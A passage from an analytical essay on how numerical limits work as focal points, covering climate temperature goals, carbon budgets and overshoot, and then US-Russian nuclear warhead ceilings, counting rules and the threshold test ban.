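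That leaves the focal point view, which they defend. The number 2 is small and whole, people understand temperature better than parts per million, and the rough argument from climate history had already given 2°C some prominence. They accept that 3°C or 2° Fahrenheit might have worked as well, but by 2010 the G8 and the Copenhagen Accord had made 2°C the only realistic candidate.

Their argument depends on their belief that the world economy could settle into either a high-emission or a low-emission pattern, and that some countries could profitably move to the low-emission pattern before their competitors did. Others would then follow, much as the abolition of slavery spread after it did not ruin the first countries to adopt it. If cutting emissions instead remains a sacrifice for each country, countries still face a prisoner's dilemma. The Jaegers accepted that no major economy would make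 serious cuts if it expected them to be economically disruptive.

### From a temperature to a national pledge

Turning a global temperature goal into a target for one country takes several steps. Because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, warming depends mainly on the total amount emitted over time. UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at current levels, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before crossing the limit. Once the budget runs out, removals have to balance any further emissions, so the budget and the rate at which emissions fall together imply a date for net zero. Governments then have to decide how much each country may emit until then.

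Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports a remaining budget for 1.5°C of 130 billion tonnes, against emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At a constant rate, the budget lasts

130 / 40 = 3.25 years.

If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years, total emissions are half of 40 × *T*. Setting this equal to 130 gives *T* = 6.5 years.

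The starting date matters a great deal because so little of the budget is left. Anderson counts the 130 billion tonnes from 2026, but he also describes UNEP's only pathway within the budget as a steady fall from 2025 to zero by 2031, which fits a count from the start of 2025. If the count does start then, about 90 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026, and emissions falling steadily from that point would have to reach zero in four and a half years.

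Suppose governments nevertheless tried to divide the 130 billion tonnes. *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy* (Keohane and Victor, 2016) puts China's share of world greenhouse gas emissions at 23 per cent and that of the United States at 12 per cent. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people and the United States about 4 per cent. Dividing the total by share of emissions or by share of population gives the following allowances, in billions of tonnes.

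| Rule for dividing the budget | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| By share of emissions | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| By share of population | 5.2 | 22.1 |

The United States would get three times as much under one rule as under the other. A rule that also counted past emissions would leave it nothing, because it has produced about a quarter of all human carbon dioxide emissions so far. There is a respectable argument for each rule, and each government can see which one favors it.

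The Paris Agreement contains no rule that turns its temperature goal into a binding limit for each country. Every party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it with a more ambitious one every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at fulfilling the pledge, but it has no duty to achieve what it pledged. No formula ensures that the pledges together are enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for individual countries but had no temperature goal. The United States stayed out of Kyoto and has left Paris, so neither design ensured that a large, unwilling state would take part.

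Some courts have tried to connect national emissions targets to the global temperature goals. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions to 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on estimates of what developed countries as a group had to do to keep warming below 2°C. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered an expert estimate that the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, based on its share of the world's population and a global budget for 1.75°C. The court found that lawmakers had left too much of the reduction in emissions until after 2030.

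In its advisory opinion of July 2025, addressed to all states, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal agreed by the Paris parties. This settled, as far as an advisory opinion can, whether 1.5°C or 2°C comes first. The court also held that governments do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges. A pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal, and a state that fails to act with due diligence may commit a wrongful act and owe reparation. The opinion is not binding in itself and did not set an emissions figure for any state. A lawyer can now use 1.5°C to argue that a government's pledge is too weak, but to say by how much, the lawyer still needs a rule from another source for dividing the effort among states.

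### What the goals organised

The temperature goals gave people in very different positions something to work towards. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is based on the 2°C target. On the eve of the Copenhagen summit, 56 newspapers used a joint editorial to name 2°C as the limit and demand that emissions peak within five to ten years. After the IPCC's 2018 report, many governments and companies adopted net-zero dates, often 2050, another round number. UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report also depends on the agreed goals, because it compares expected emissions with the levels that would meet them.

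Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of all countries have submitted new emissions pledges in the current round. Fully implementing them would cut global emissions from 2025 levels by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Governments would need cuts of 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035 to limit the overshoot of 1.5°C as far as UNEP still considers possible. Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who did not know the danger threshold, also pledged less than their group's target.

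Emissions have not clearly fallen. UNEP's 2026 report estimates them at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases in terms of carbon dioxide. According to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026), that is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the estimate is uncertain by 5.5 billion tonnes either way. Emissions from fossil fuels rose slightly, and the small overall decline came partly from a milder wildfire year, so nobody can yet say that emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions and 124 increased them.

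Projections of warming this century have changed more than emissions have. The table shows projected warming by 2100 in three successive editions of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report*. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the abstract of the 2025 edition.

| Edition | Current policies | Pledges fully implemented |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

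The 2026 edition projects about 2.1°C of warming if governments also meet their net-zero targets. UNEP's separate report on overshoot, published a month earlier, projected 1.8°C for a similar scenario.

Much of the movement in the table has little to do with new effort. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025, and UNEP warned that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that Anne Olhoff, the 2026 report's lead author, attributed that year's worse outlook to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. The gap between what governments pledge and what their policies would achieve also seemed to narrow in 2026, largely because UNEP had stopped counting the broken American pledge.

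### Did the goals cause any of this?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected about 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. Supporters of the temperature goals can fairly point to the fall in projections since then and to the growth of renewable energy. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than expected since Paris, and solar power seven times faster.

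The effect of the goals is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same decades without them. Germany was subsidising solar power on a large scale well before the Paris Agreement, and Chinese manufacturers then drove down the price of panels. Governments have also promoted renewables to reduce air pollution or dependence on imported fuel. The goals may still have influenced the subsidies that made solar panels cheap, even if someone who buys panels for their price never thinks about 1.5°C.

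Comparing countries does not help much either, because all of them are subject to the same global goal and there is no group without one. Countries with ambitious pledges may cut emissions faster, but governments that already intend to cut emissions find ambitious pledges easier to make. UNEP's review of more than 220 climate policies found that many had delivered real reductions. This is good evidence that policies can work, but weaker evidence that a temperature goal led governments to adopt them.

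The record fits Keohane and Victor's distinction between shallow coordination, which they thought governments had achieved by 2016, and the deep cooperation that effective cuts require. Governments give up little by adopting a shared goal, common reporting dates and comparable pledges. Closing coal plants early is much more expensive, and no world authority can compel it. The two largest emitters together produced only about a third of emissions, so they could not solve the problem alone.

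### The case against the number

In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel argued in *Nature* that governments should drop the 2°C goal. They thought it was effectively unachievable and had let politicians pretend to act while doing little. They also considered surface temperature a poor measure of the strain on the climate, since the air had warmed slowly for some years while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They proposed tracking several "vital signs" instead, including ocean heat content.

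*Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), a reply to critics, compared using several climate indicators with the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's earlier programme against poverty, which had many goals and indicators. It added that trade policy does not revolve around a single number either, and called for indicators tied to what firms and governments can deliver.

The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf objected that ocean heat would make a bad policy goal, because it will keep rising for centuries after surface temperatures stabilise. By Schelling's reasoning, the proposal's extra detail would also weaken the focal point. A government with a dozen indicators to choose from can usually find one on which it is doing well. Still, Victor and Kennel were right that the 2°C goal did not specify what a ministry or a company should do, and a set of narrower goals might have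 been easier to enforce.

Oliver Geden, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, was more concerned with what would happen when the goal failed. Project Syndicate's *Beyond the two degree target* argues that climate scientists would at some point have to say that holding warming to 2°C was impossible, and that simply moving to 2.5°C or 3°C would not be enough. The old number had drawn its authority from science, so replacing it with whatever had become feasible would suggest that the limit had always been negotiable. After Paris, Geden argued that governments should make net-zero emissions the central goal of policy instead of a temperature. Each country, city or company can check its own progress towards zero emissions, which it cannot do with a global temperature goal.

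In *Going beyond two degrees*, Jordan, Rayner and colleagues (2013) examined four alternatives to the 2°C target. They found that some had risks and uncertainties serious enough that policymakers might return to 2°C as the least unattractive option. This modest defence of the target does not depend on anyone expecting it to be met.

Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, and the lawyer Lavanya Rajamani argued in *Science* in 2025 that the duty to pursue 1.5°C continues after warming passes that level. Harm increases with each fraction of a degree, so a government that has helped to miss the goal still has reason to limit the excess and bring the temperature back down. When UNEP published its 2026 report, Rogelj wrote that past inaction had closed off some options but that ambitious cuts could "still prevent much greater harm".

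Rogelj's reply is a good answer to the claim that a missed goal is useless. It is a weaker answer to Victor and Kennel's complaint that governments can endorse a temperature goal and do little to meet it, because they could treat a goal of returning to that temperature the same way.

### How anyone would know

A single hot year does not breach the Paris goal. Global warming first exceeded 1.5°C for a calendar year in 2024, and September 2026 was 1.63°C warmer than the pre-industrial average for the month. But natural variations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can lift one year well above the trend, so scientists compare an average over several decades, commonly 20 years, with the average for 1850–1900. The Paris Agreement does not specify the length of the average or who would declare a breach.

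Averaging reduces the risk of a false alarm but delays confirmation that warming has reached 1.5°C. Human activity has warmed the world by nearly 1.4°C, and the figure is rising by about a quarter of a degree per decade. If that rate continued, the trend would reach 1.5°C around 2030. The average for the preceding 20 years lags about ten years behind the trend, so it would not reach 1.5°C until around 2040. Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office and his colleagues have proposed shortening the delay by averaging the last ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten.

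Shorter averages give an earlier warning. The World Meteorological Organization estimated a 75 per cent chance that average warming for 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C, the Red Cross's Climate Centre reported. UNEP concluded in 2026, before the 20-year average had passed 1.5°C, that a breach on that measure was "imminent and unavoidable", because the remaining carbon budget was too small for any plausible rate of emissions cuts.

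The choice of average has caused little diplomatic trouble because no penalty depends on the measurement, so states have little reason to dispute it. Any breach is also collective, so an inspector could establish that the world had passed 1.5°C but not which government had broken a rule.

### Passing the line

UN officials began to say openly in 2025 that warming would exceed 1.5°C. In a message recorded shortly before the COP30 climate summit in Belém, Brazil, Secretary-General António Guterres called a temporary overshoot "inevitable" (United Nations, *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are 'Rewriting the Rules' of Energy*, 2025). An overshoot means exceeding the limit and later returning below it. At the summit, governments launched a "Belém Mission to 1.5" but did not agree on a plan to phase out fossil fuels. Dinakar's *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of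 another weak summit* (2025) reports that R. R. Rashmi, a former Indian climate negotiator, complained that the summit's text contained no clear road map to 1.5°C.

Argus Media reported in September 2026 that UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, had said the goal was still 1.5°C but "must now be approached from above". This means warming would exceed 1.5°C before returning to it. In the lowest-overshoot pathway in UNEP's Emissions Gap Report, published the following month, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. UNEP gives this pathway a 66 per cent chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50 per cent chance of returning warming to 1.5°C or below by 2100.

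The Jaegers' comparison with a speed limit describes exceeding a temperature goal better than returning to it. A driver who brakes is under the limit within seconds, whereas UNEP's overshoot report estimates that a decade of warming at the current rate could take 50 years to reverse. Returning would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, equal to eight years of current emissions. The Jaegers cited an estimate that removal would cost no more than €40 a tonne. At that price, the total could reach €12.8 trillion, and capturing carbon dioxide from the air with machines currently costs several times as much per tonne. Even after temperatures fell, extinct species would not come back and the sea would continue to rise.

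A goal that permits overshoot also needs limits on the overshoot. Geden and the economist Andreas Löschel pointed out in 2017 that unless governments specify how far and for how long warming may exceed the goal, they can postpone action indefinitely and still claim to be pursuing it. Governments have not agreed on any such limits. Debra Roberts, a lead author of UNEP's overshoot report, described 1.8°C as "the kind of maximum", because measures to bring temperatures back down become much less feasible beyond it. A new focal point could form at 1.8°C, although the number is less simple than 2 and no treaty sets it as a goal.

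Critics of the overshoot report worried more about its tone. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, said that it neglected the phase-out of fossil fuels and risked becoming "a call to apathy". He feared that people who hear that a breach is unavoidable might conclude that further effort is pointless. UNEP tried to prevent that reading by insisting that warming above 1.5°C was neither safe nor acceptable.

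At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the final draft of the main decision reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while acknowledging that warming would exceed it within a few years, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The draft also recognised a need to limit the size and length of the overshoot. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft, mainly because it did not mention fossil fuels, and the summit ended without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) notes that the draft therefore has no standing.

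This was the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The United States had left the Paris Agreement in January and sent no delegation. The countries that attended disagreed mainly over fossil fuels, carbon capture and money. Both the draft and the European Union's statement rejecting it affirmed the 1.5°C goal, so the draft's text on 1.5°C did not cause its failure. Governments still shared the goal, though they could not agree on what it required of them. They postponed talks on what countries must do once warming passes 1.5°C to the next summit, in Addis Ababa in 2027.

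## The record of nuclear ceilings and the 150-kiloton test limit

Unlike a temperature goal, a ceiling on warheads gives each government its own limit, so only one side can be responsible for each breach. Washington and Moscow agreed on a series of such ceilings between 1972 and 2010. In 1974 they also agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the yield of the other's tests because it could not be counted.

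In 1946, before anyone discussed a ceiling on nuclear weapons, the United States proposed prohibiting them. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international agency a monopoly over atomic energy, with the power to inspect anything. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and was not interested in the plan, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009). By the time the two governments negotiated seriously over long-range weapons, each had thousands of warheads and prohibition was no longer an option.

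### The sequence of limits

The ceilings apply to strategic weapons, which are the long-range land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers that can reach the other country's homeland. A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that fires a missile. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

| Agreement | Main limits | What became of it |
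|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Freeze on land-based launchers; up to 710 submarine tubes for the US and 950 for the USSR | Lapsed in 1977, though both sides said they would keep to it |
| Vladivostok understanding, 1974 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads | Became the basis of SALT II |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250, with lower limits for multiple-warhead missiles | Never entered into force |
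| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | In force 1994–2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 warheads each by the end of 2012 | In force 2003–2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total | In force 2011–2026 |

The START II treaty would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026).

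From 1977 to 1994, no ratified treaty capped either side's strategic launchers, yet for most of that time both governments behaved roughly as if one did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II as "fatally flawed", but his administration took what Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* calls the "strange course" of observing the treaty without ratifying it. In 1985 it retired a missile submarine to stay within one of the limits when a newer boat went to sea. In November 1986 it exceeded the treaty's ceiling of 1,320 by fitting cruise missiles to one more B-52 bomber than allowed. The ceiling had held for seven years without legal force, which is about the best evidence in the nuclear record that a number can work as a focal point. It helped that the limits were close to what both sides had planned to deploy anyway.

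### Why the totals were equal

The SALT I totals were unequal. Counting those under construction, the Soviet Union had about 2,360 missile launchers and the United States about 1,710. American negotiators could defend the gap because the United States had many more heavy bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. But that defence took some explaining, while opponents only had to cite the two totals. When Congress approved the agreement, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. Two years later at Vladivostok, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, and every later ceiling has been the same for both sides.

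Equal totals gave the two sides an obvious place to stop, as round numbers did for Schelling's bargainers. Moscow relied on very large land-based missiles and Washington more on submarines and bombers, and there was no accepted rate for exchanging one kind for another. If either side claimed 10 per cent more to compensate for some disadvantage, the other could cite one of its own. With equal totals, the negotiators did not have to agree on an exchange rate, provided that each side could fill its total as it liked. New START explicitly gives each party the right to determine the composition and structure of its own forces, according to the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

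The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits, fixing the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

The principle of equality left the number open. In July 2009 Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced that the new treaty would allow between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads and between 500 and 1,100 missiles and bombers, and their negotiators spent the next nine months bargaining within those ranges. The U.S. Department of State said the final limits rested on rigorous analysis by Pentagon planners. Such an analysis can establish the fewest weapons a military will accept, but it probably could not show that a limit of 1,550 warheads was better than one of 1,500.

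### Counting what a satellite can see

In SALT I, each side promised to verify the agreement with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and not to interfere with the other's. This largely determined what the treaty could limit. Missile silos take many months to dig and are hard to hide from above, and submarines come out of a few known shipyards. But warheads sit under the missile's nose cone, hidden from cameras, and the Soviet government would not admit inspectors. The negotiators therefore limited launchers as a proxy for the warheads that people feared.

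The proxy soon failed. By the mid-1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles and was putting about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles at sea. That gives

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 6,610 warheads

from 1,046 launchers. None of this required a new silo or submarine tube, so none of it broke the freeze. The Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles, including 308 very large ones that could carry ten each.

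SALT II used flight tests, which both sides could watch with radar, to identify missiles with multiple warheads. If a government had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it carried. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type. New START counts the actual number on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

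Each change brought the count closer to the real number of warheads and demanded more trust. The number attributed to a missile could be badly wrong. START I counted a Trident submarine missile as eight warheads, though today it typically carries four or five. But a government could apply the START I rule from a distance once it knew how many missiles the other side had. Inspectors checking the New START count had to visit a base, choose a missile and look at its front end. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

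The Moscow Treaty, by contrast, set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads without defining which warheads counted. It added no inspections of its own, so each government judged its own compliance.

### One bomber, one warhead

Counting rules matter most for bombers. An American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but its weapons have been in storage since 1992, when the Air Force took its bombers off alert. A treaty could therefore plausibly assign the same aircraft at least four different warhead counts.

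| Way of counting one B-52 | Warheads |
|---|---|
| What it can carry | 20 |
| START I rule for most American cruise-missile bombers | 10 |
| New START rule | 1 |
| What it carries on an ordinary day | 0 |

To see what the New START rule does to a whole force, take the one that the Pentagon planned under the treaty, with 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers. The bombers count as 60 warheads, which leaves 1,490 for the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates in *The Aftermath* that up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers. If the Air Force loaded them all, the actual total would be

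1,490 + 800 = 2,290.

The treaty total would remain at 1,550. The actual figure is higher than the 2,200 that the Moscow Treaty allowed.

New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* quickly disputed the claim that the treaty cut warheads by a third. A country already at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range would have had to remove only 150 weapons, less than 9 per cent, and with the bomber rule it might not have had to remove any. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports arms control, also pointed out that the United States and Russia could deploy almost as many warheads as before and did not have to destroy any.

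The bomber counting rule has a reasonable defence. Counting the weapons actually loaded on bombers would have given zero, and counting the weapons they could carry would have included weapons stored in bunkers. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack, and a lenient rule gives both sides a reason to prefer them to missiles. But the rule means that the limit of 1,550 warheads is not a limit on the actual number of warheads.

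### What the ceilings did

New START gave military planners a figure for the other side's future forces. FAS writes that both governments planned their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. Without such a figure, planners have to prepare for the largest force the adversary could build, and the adversary's planners see those preparations and do the same.

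The treaty also made small changes visible, because the two governments exchanged detailed data twice a year, notified each other when they moved weapons, and let inspectors check samples of what they declared. In 2021 the data showed that Russia had over 100 more deployed warheads than a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year*. American officials could see that Russia was still below the ceiling of 1,550, whereas without a ceiling the increase might have looked like the start of a build-up.

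The Quincy Institute credits New START with bringing strategic forces down to levels last seen in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused, because the steepest reductions followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when Moscow could no longer afford its arsenal and Washington had less reason to match it. But the US Navy closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines to comply with New START, and analysts think Russia took warheads off several types of missile for the same reason.

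The United States and Russia had less information about each other's arsenals even before New START ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data. That spring the United States reported 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers and urged Russia to publish its totals too, according to HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*. The United States then withheld its data as well.

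In its compliance report for 2024, the State Department said Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. A few extra warheads make no military difference, and no penalty followed. But after the inspections and data sharing ended, the estimate had to rely on intelligence, and even the best-resourced intelligence services in the world could not determine whether Russia was over the limit.

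### What the ceilings left open

A limit on deployed strategic warheads does not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons. Kommersant's *Три в уме* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures of 4,400 usable warheads for Russia and 3,700 for the United States. The limit of 1,550 is about 35 per cent of the Russian total and about 42 per cent of the American one. In testimony to Congress, Gebara (2026) counted about 2,000 Russian tactical weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and an underwater drone of a kind that did not exist when the treaty was signed.

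The reserves matter because both sides have room to load them. FAS estimates how many warheads each could add to its existing forces.

| | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 400 | 400–500 | up to 800 weapons available |
| Russia | about 400 | 200–300 | hundreds |

Loading more warheads onto the bombers would take days or weeks. The submarines would take many months because each has to return to port, and the land-based missiles would take longer still. FAS thinks a full upload is highly unlikely, but if both governments did it, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The limit of 800 on all launchers, deployed or not, restrained this somewhat by preventing either side from keeping a large stock of empty silos and tubes.

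### Schelling's complaint

Thomas Schelling, who helped found the theory of arms control, argued in "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, Winter 1985–86) that negotiators had gone wrong after 1972. They had stopped asking what kinds of weapons made war more or less likely and pursued lower numbers for their own sake. At the start of the 1960s, he and Morton Halperin had defined the purposes of arms control as making war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less expensive to prepare for. None of these necessarily requires fewer weapons.

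A simple calculation shows why the kind of weapon matters. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo, and each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. If one side fires everything, it destroys 500 of the other's missiles and has none left, while the other side still has 500, so attacking first would be foolish. Now suppose the two sides agree to cut their missiles to 100 each but put ten warheads on every one. An attacker can fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of its opponent's, and keep 80. The agreement leaves each side with as many warheads as before and far fewer missiles, but it gives each a strong reason to strike first.

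Schelling was writing at a low point for arms control. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), hardliners in the Reagan administration had compiled a long list of alleged Soviet treaty violations, "some true, mostly over the top", to block new agreements. In *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, observed that conservatives blamed the talks for failing to stop the Soviet build-up and liberals blamed them for failing to stop the arms race. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union rely more on parallel restraint, without a treaty.

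The pessimism soon proved partly wrong. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range, and a limit of zero fit Schelling's own theory very well. The START I negotiators then addressed part of the complaint by using numerical limits to discourage the weapons that worried Schelling. The treaty cut the Soviet force of very large missiles from 308 to 154 and counted bombers leniently. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, though about half of them could carry three.

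Schelling's earlier work on focal points also suggests why negotiators might choose a number over "stability". Stability is the better goal, but nobody can count it, and each side tends to regard its own weapons as stabilising. His criticism of numerical limits fits the launcher limits of the 1970s, which allowed the decade's most dangerous trend to continue. It fits START less well, because the treaty's counting rules served some of the purpose he thought arms control had lost.

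### After February 2026

New START could be extended only once, by up to five years, and Joe Biden and Putin had used that extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But in an interview published in January 2026 he said, "If it expires, it expires," and that he would get a better agreement, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

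New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but no American official did. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The following week, the State Department's Christopher Yeaw was asked about a gentlemen's agreement to observe the limits and said he knew of none (Antiwar.com, *State Department Official*).

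Lavrov's offer resembles the repeated game of mutual restraint, but neither side was still sending the other the data that would reveal a breach. Such restraint also requires both sides to accept the same limit. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that Russia's lead in tactical weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage" to the United States, and that future talks had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing stockpile. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him as saying that the old limits were "no longer relevant in 2026".

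It is less clear what the two militaries have done about the numbers. Five days after the treaty expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. But in March Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that each of the 14 boats had 20 tubes, the treaty-era figure, as Defense One (2026) reported. Congress had provided $62 million to reopen the closed tubes, but only for work after 1 March, and FAS expected the job to take months or years, so the Semafor report may have been premature. The Air Force said it was ready to put several warheads on its land-based missiles and make all its B-52s nuclear-capable if directed, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*.

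The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted in May that Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers. This is an estimate of capacity and does not show that Russia had begun adding them.

Some US-Russian cooperation outlasted the treaty. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the hotlines still worked and that arrangements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place (Куницына, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). These rest on separate agreements that don't require either side to give up weapons. He was much gloomier about the ceilings. In July he said that Washington had chosen an arms race by refusing to keep the limits voluntarily (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). By August, half a year after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that there was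 no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

American analysts have begun to propose other numbers. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) argues for roughly 2,400 deployed warheads, about 55 per cent above the old ceiling. A think tank can derive such a force requirement from American strategy, but the number is not yet a focal point because Russia has no reason to stop at it.

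The old ceilings were easy to agree on because the United States and Russia had similar arsenals and could accept equal totals. The demand to include China removes that advantage. China has about 620 warheads, which the Pentagon expects to grow to 1,000 by 2030. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would permit China a large build-up, while one near China's present level would require deep cuts by the United States and Russia. Under a freeze, China would have to accept a lower limit than the other two, as Japan resented doing in 1922. Russia also wants the British and French arsenals considered, at about 225 and 290 warheads, which would make five unequal arsenals with no ratio as obvious as one to one. The British and French governments also cite the difference in size as a reason to stay out.

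In late September Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In October he called the absence of any treaty framework "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their statement, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement contains no numbers, and Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, found no timetable, format or commitment to a new treaty.

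Ryabkov told Interfax the next day that the leaders had found a common denominator that might serve as a starting point, but that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, whether between two parties or three (*Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). The three governments could agree on the oldest and simplest line, that nobody should fight a nuclear war, but they had no agreed limit on nuclear weapons.

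As is normal for such agreements, New START ended because its term ran out, whether or not it had achieved its purpose. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed START and seven other agreements as possible models for limits on AI and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

Inspectors can count warheads if a government lets them in, but even a cooperative government can measure the power of an underground explosion only approximately. For 14 years the two superpowers had to judge each other's tests from thousands of kilometres away.

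The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the National Academies describe as the first major nuclear treaty, prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the limit was about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Danger does not suddenly increase at 150 kilotons. The limit made it harder to develop large new warheads but left weapons designers free to do most of what they wanted.

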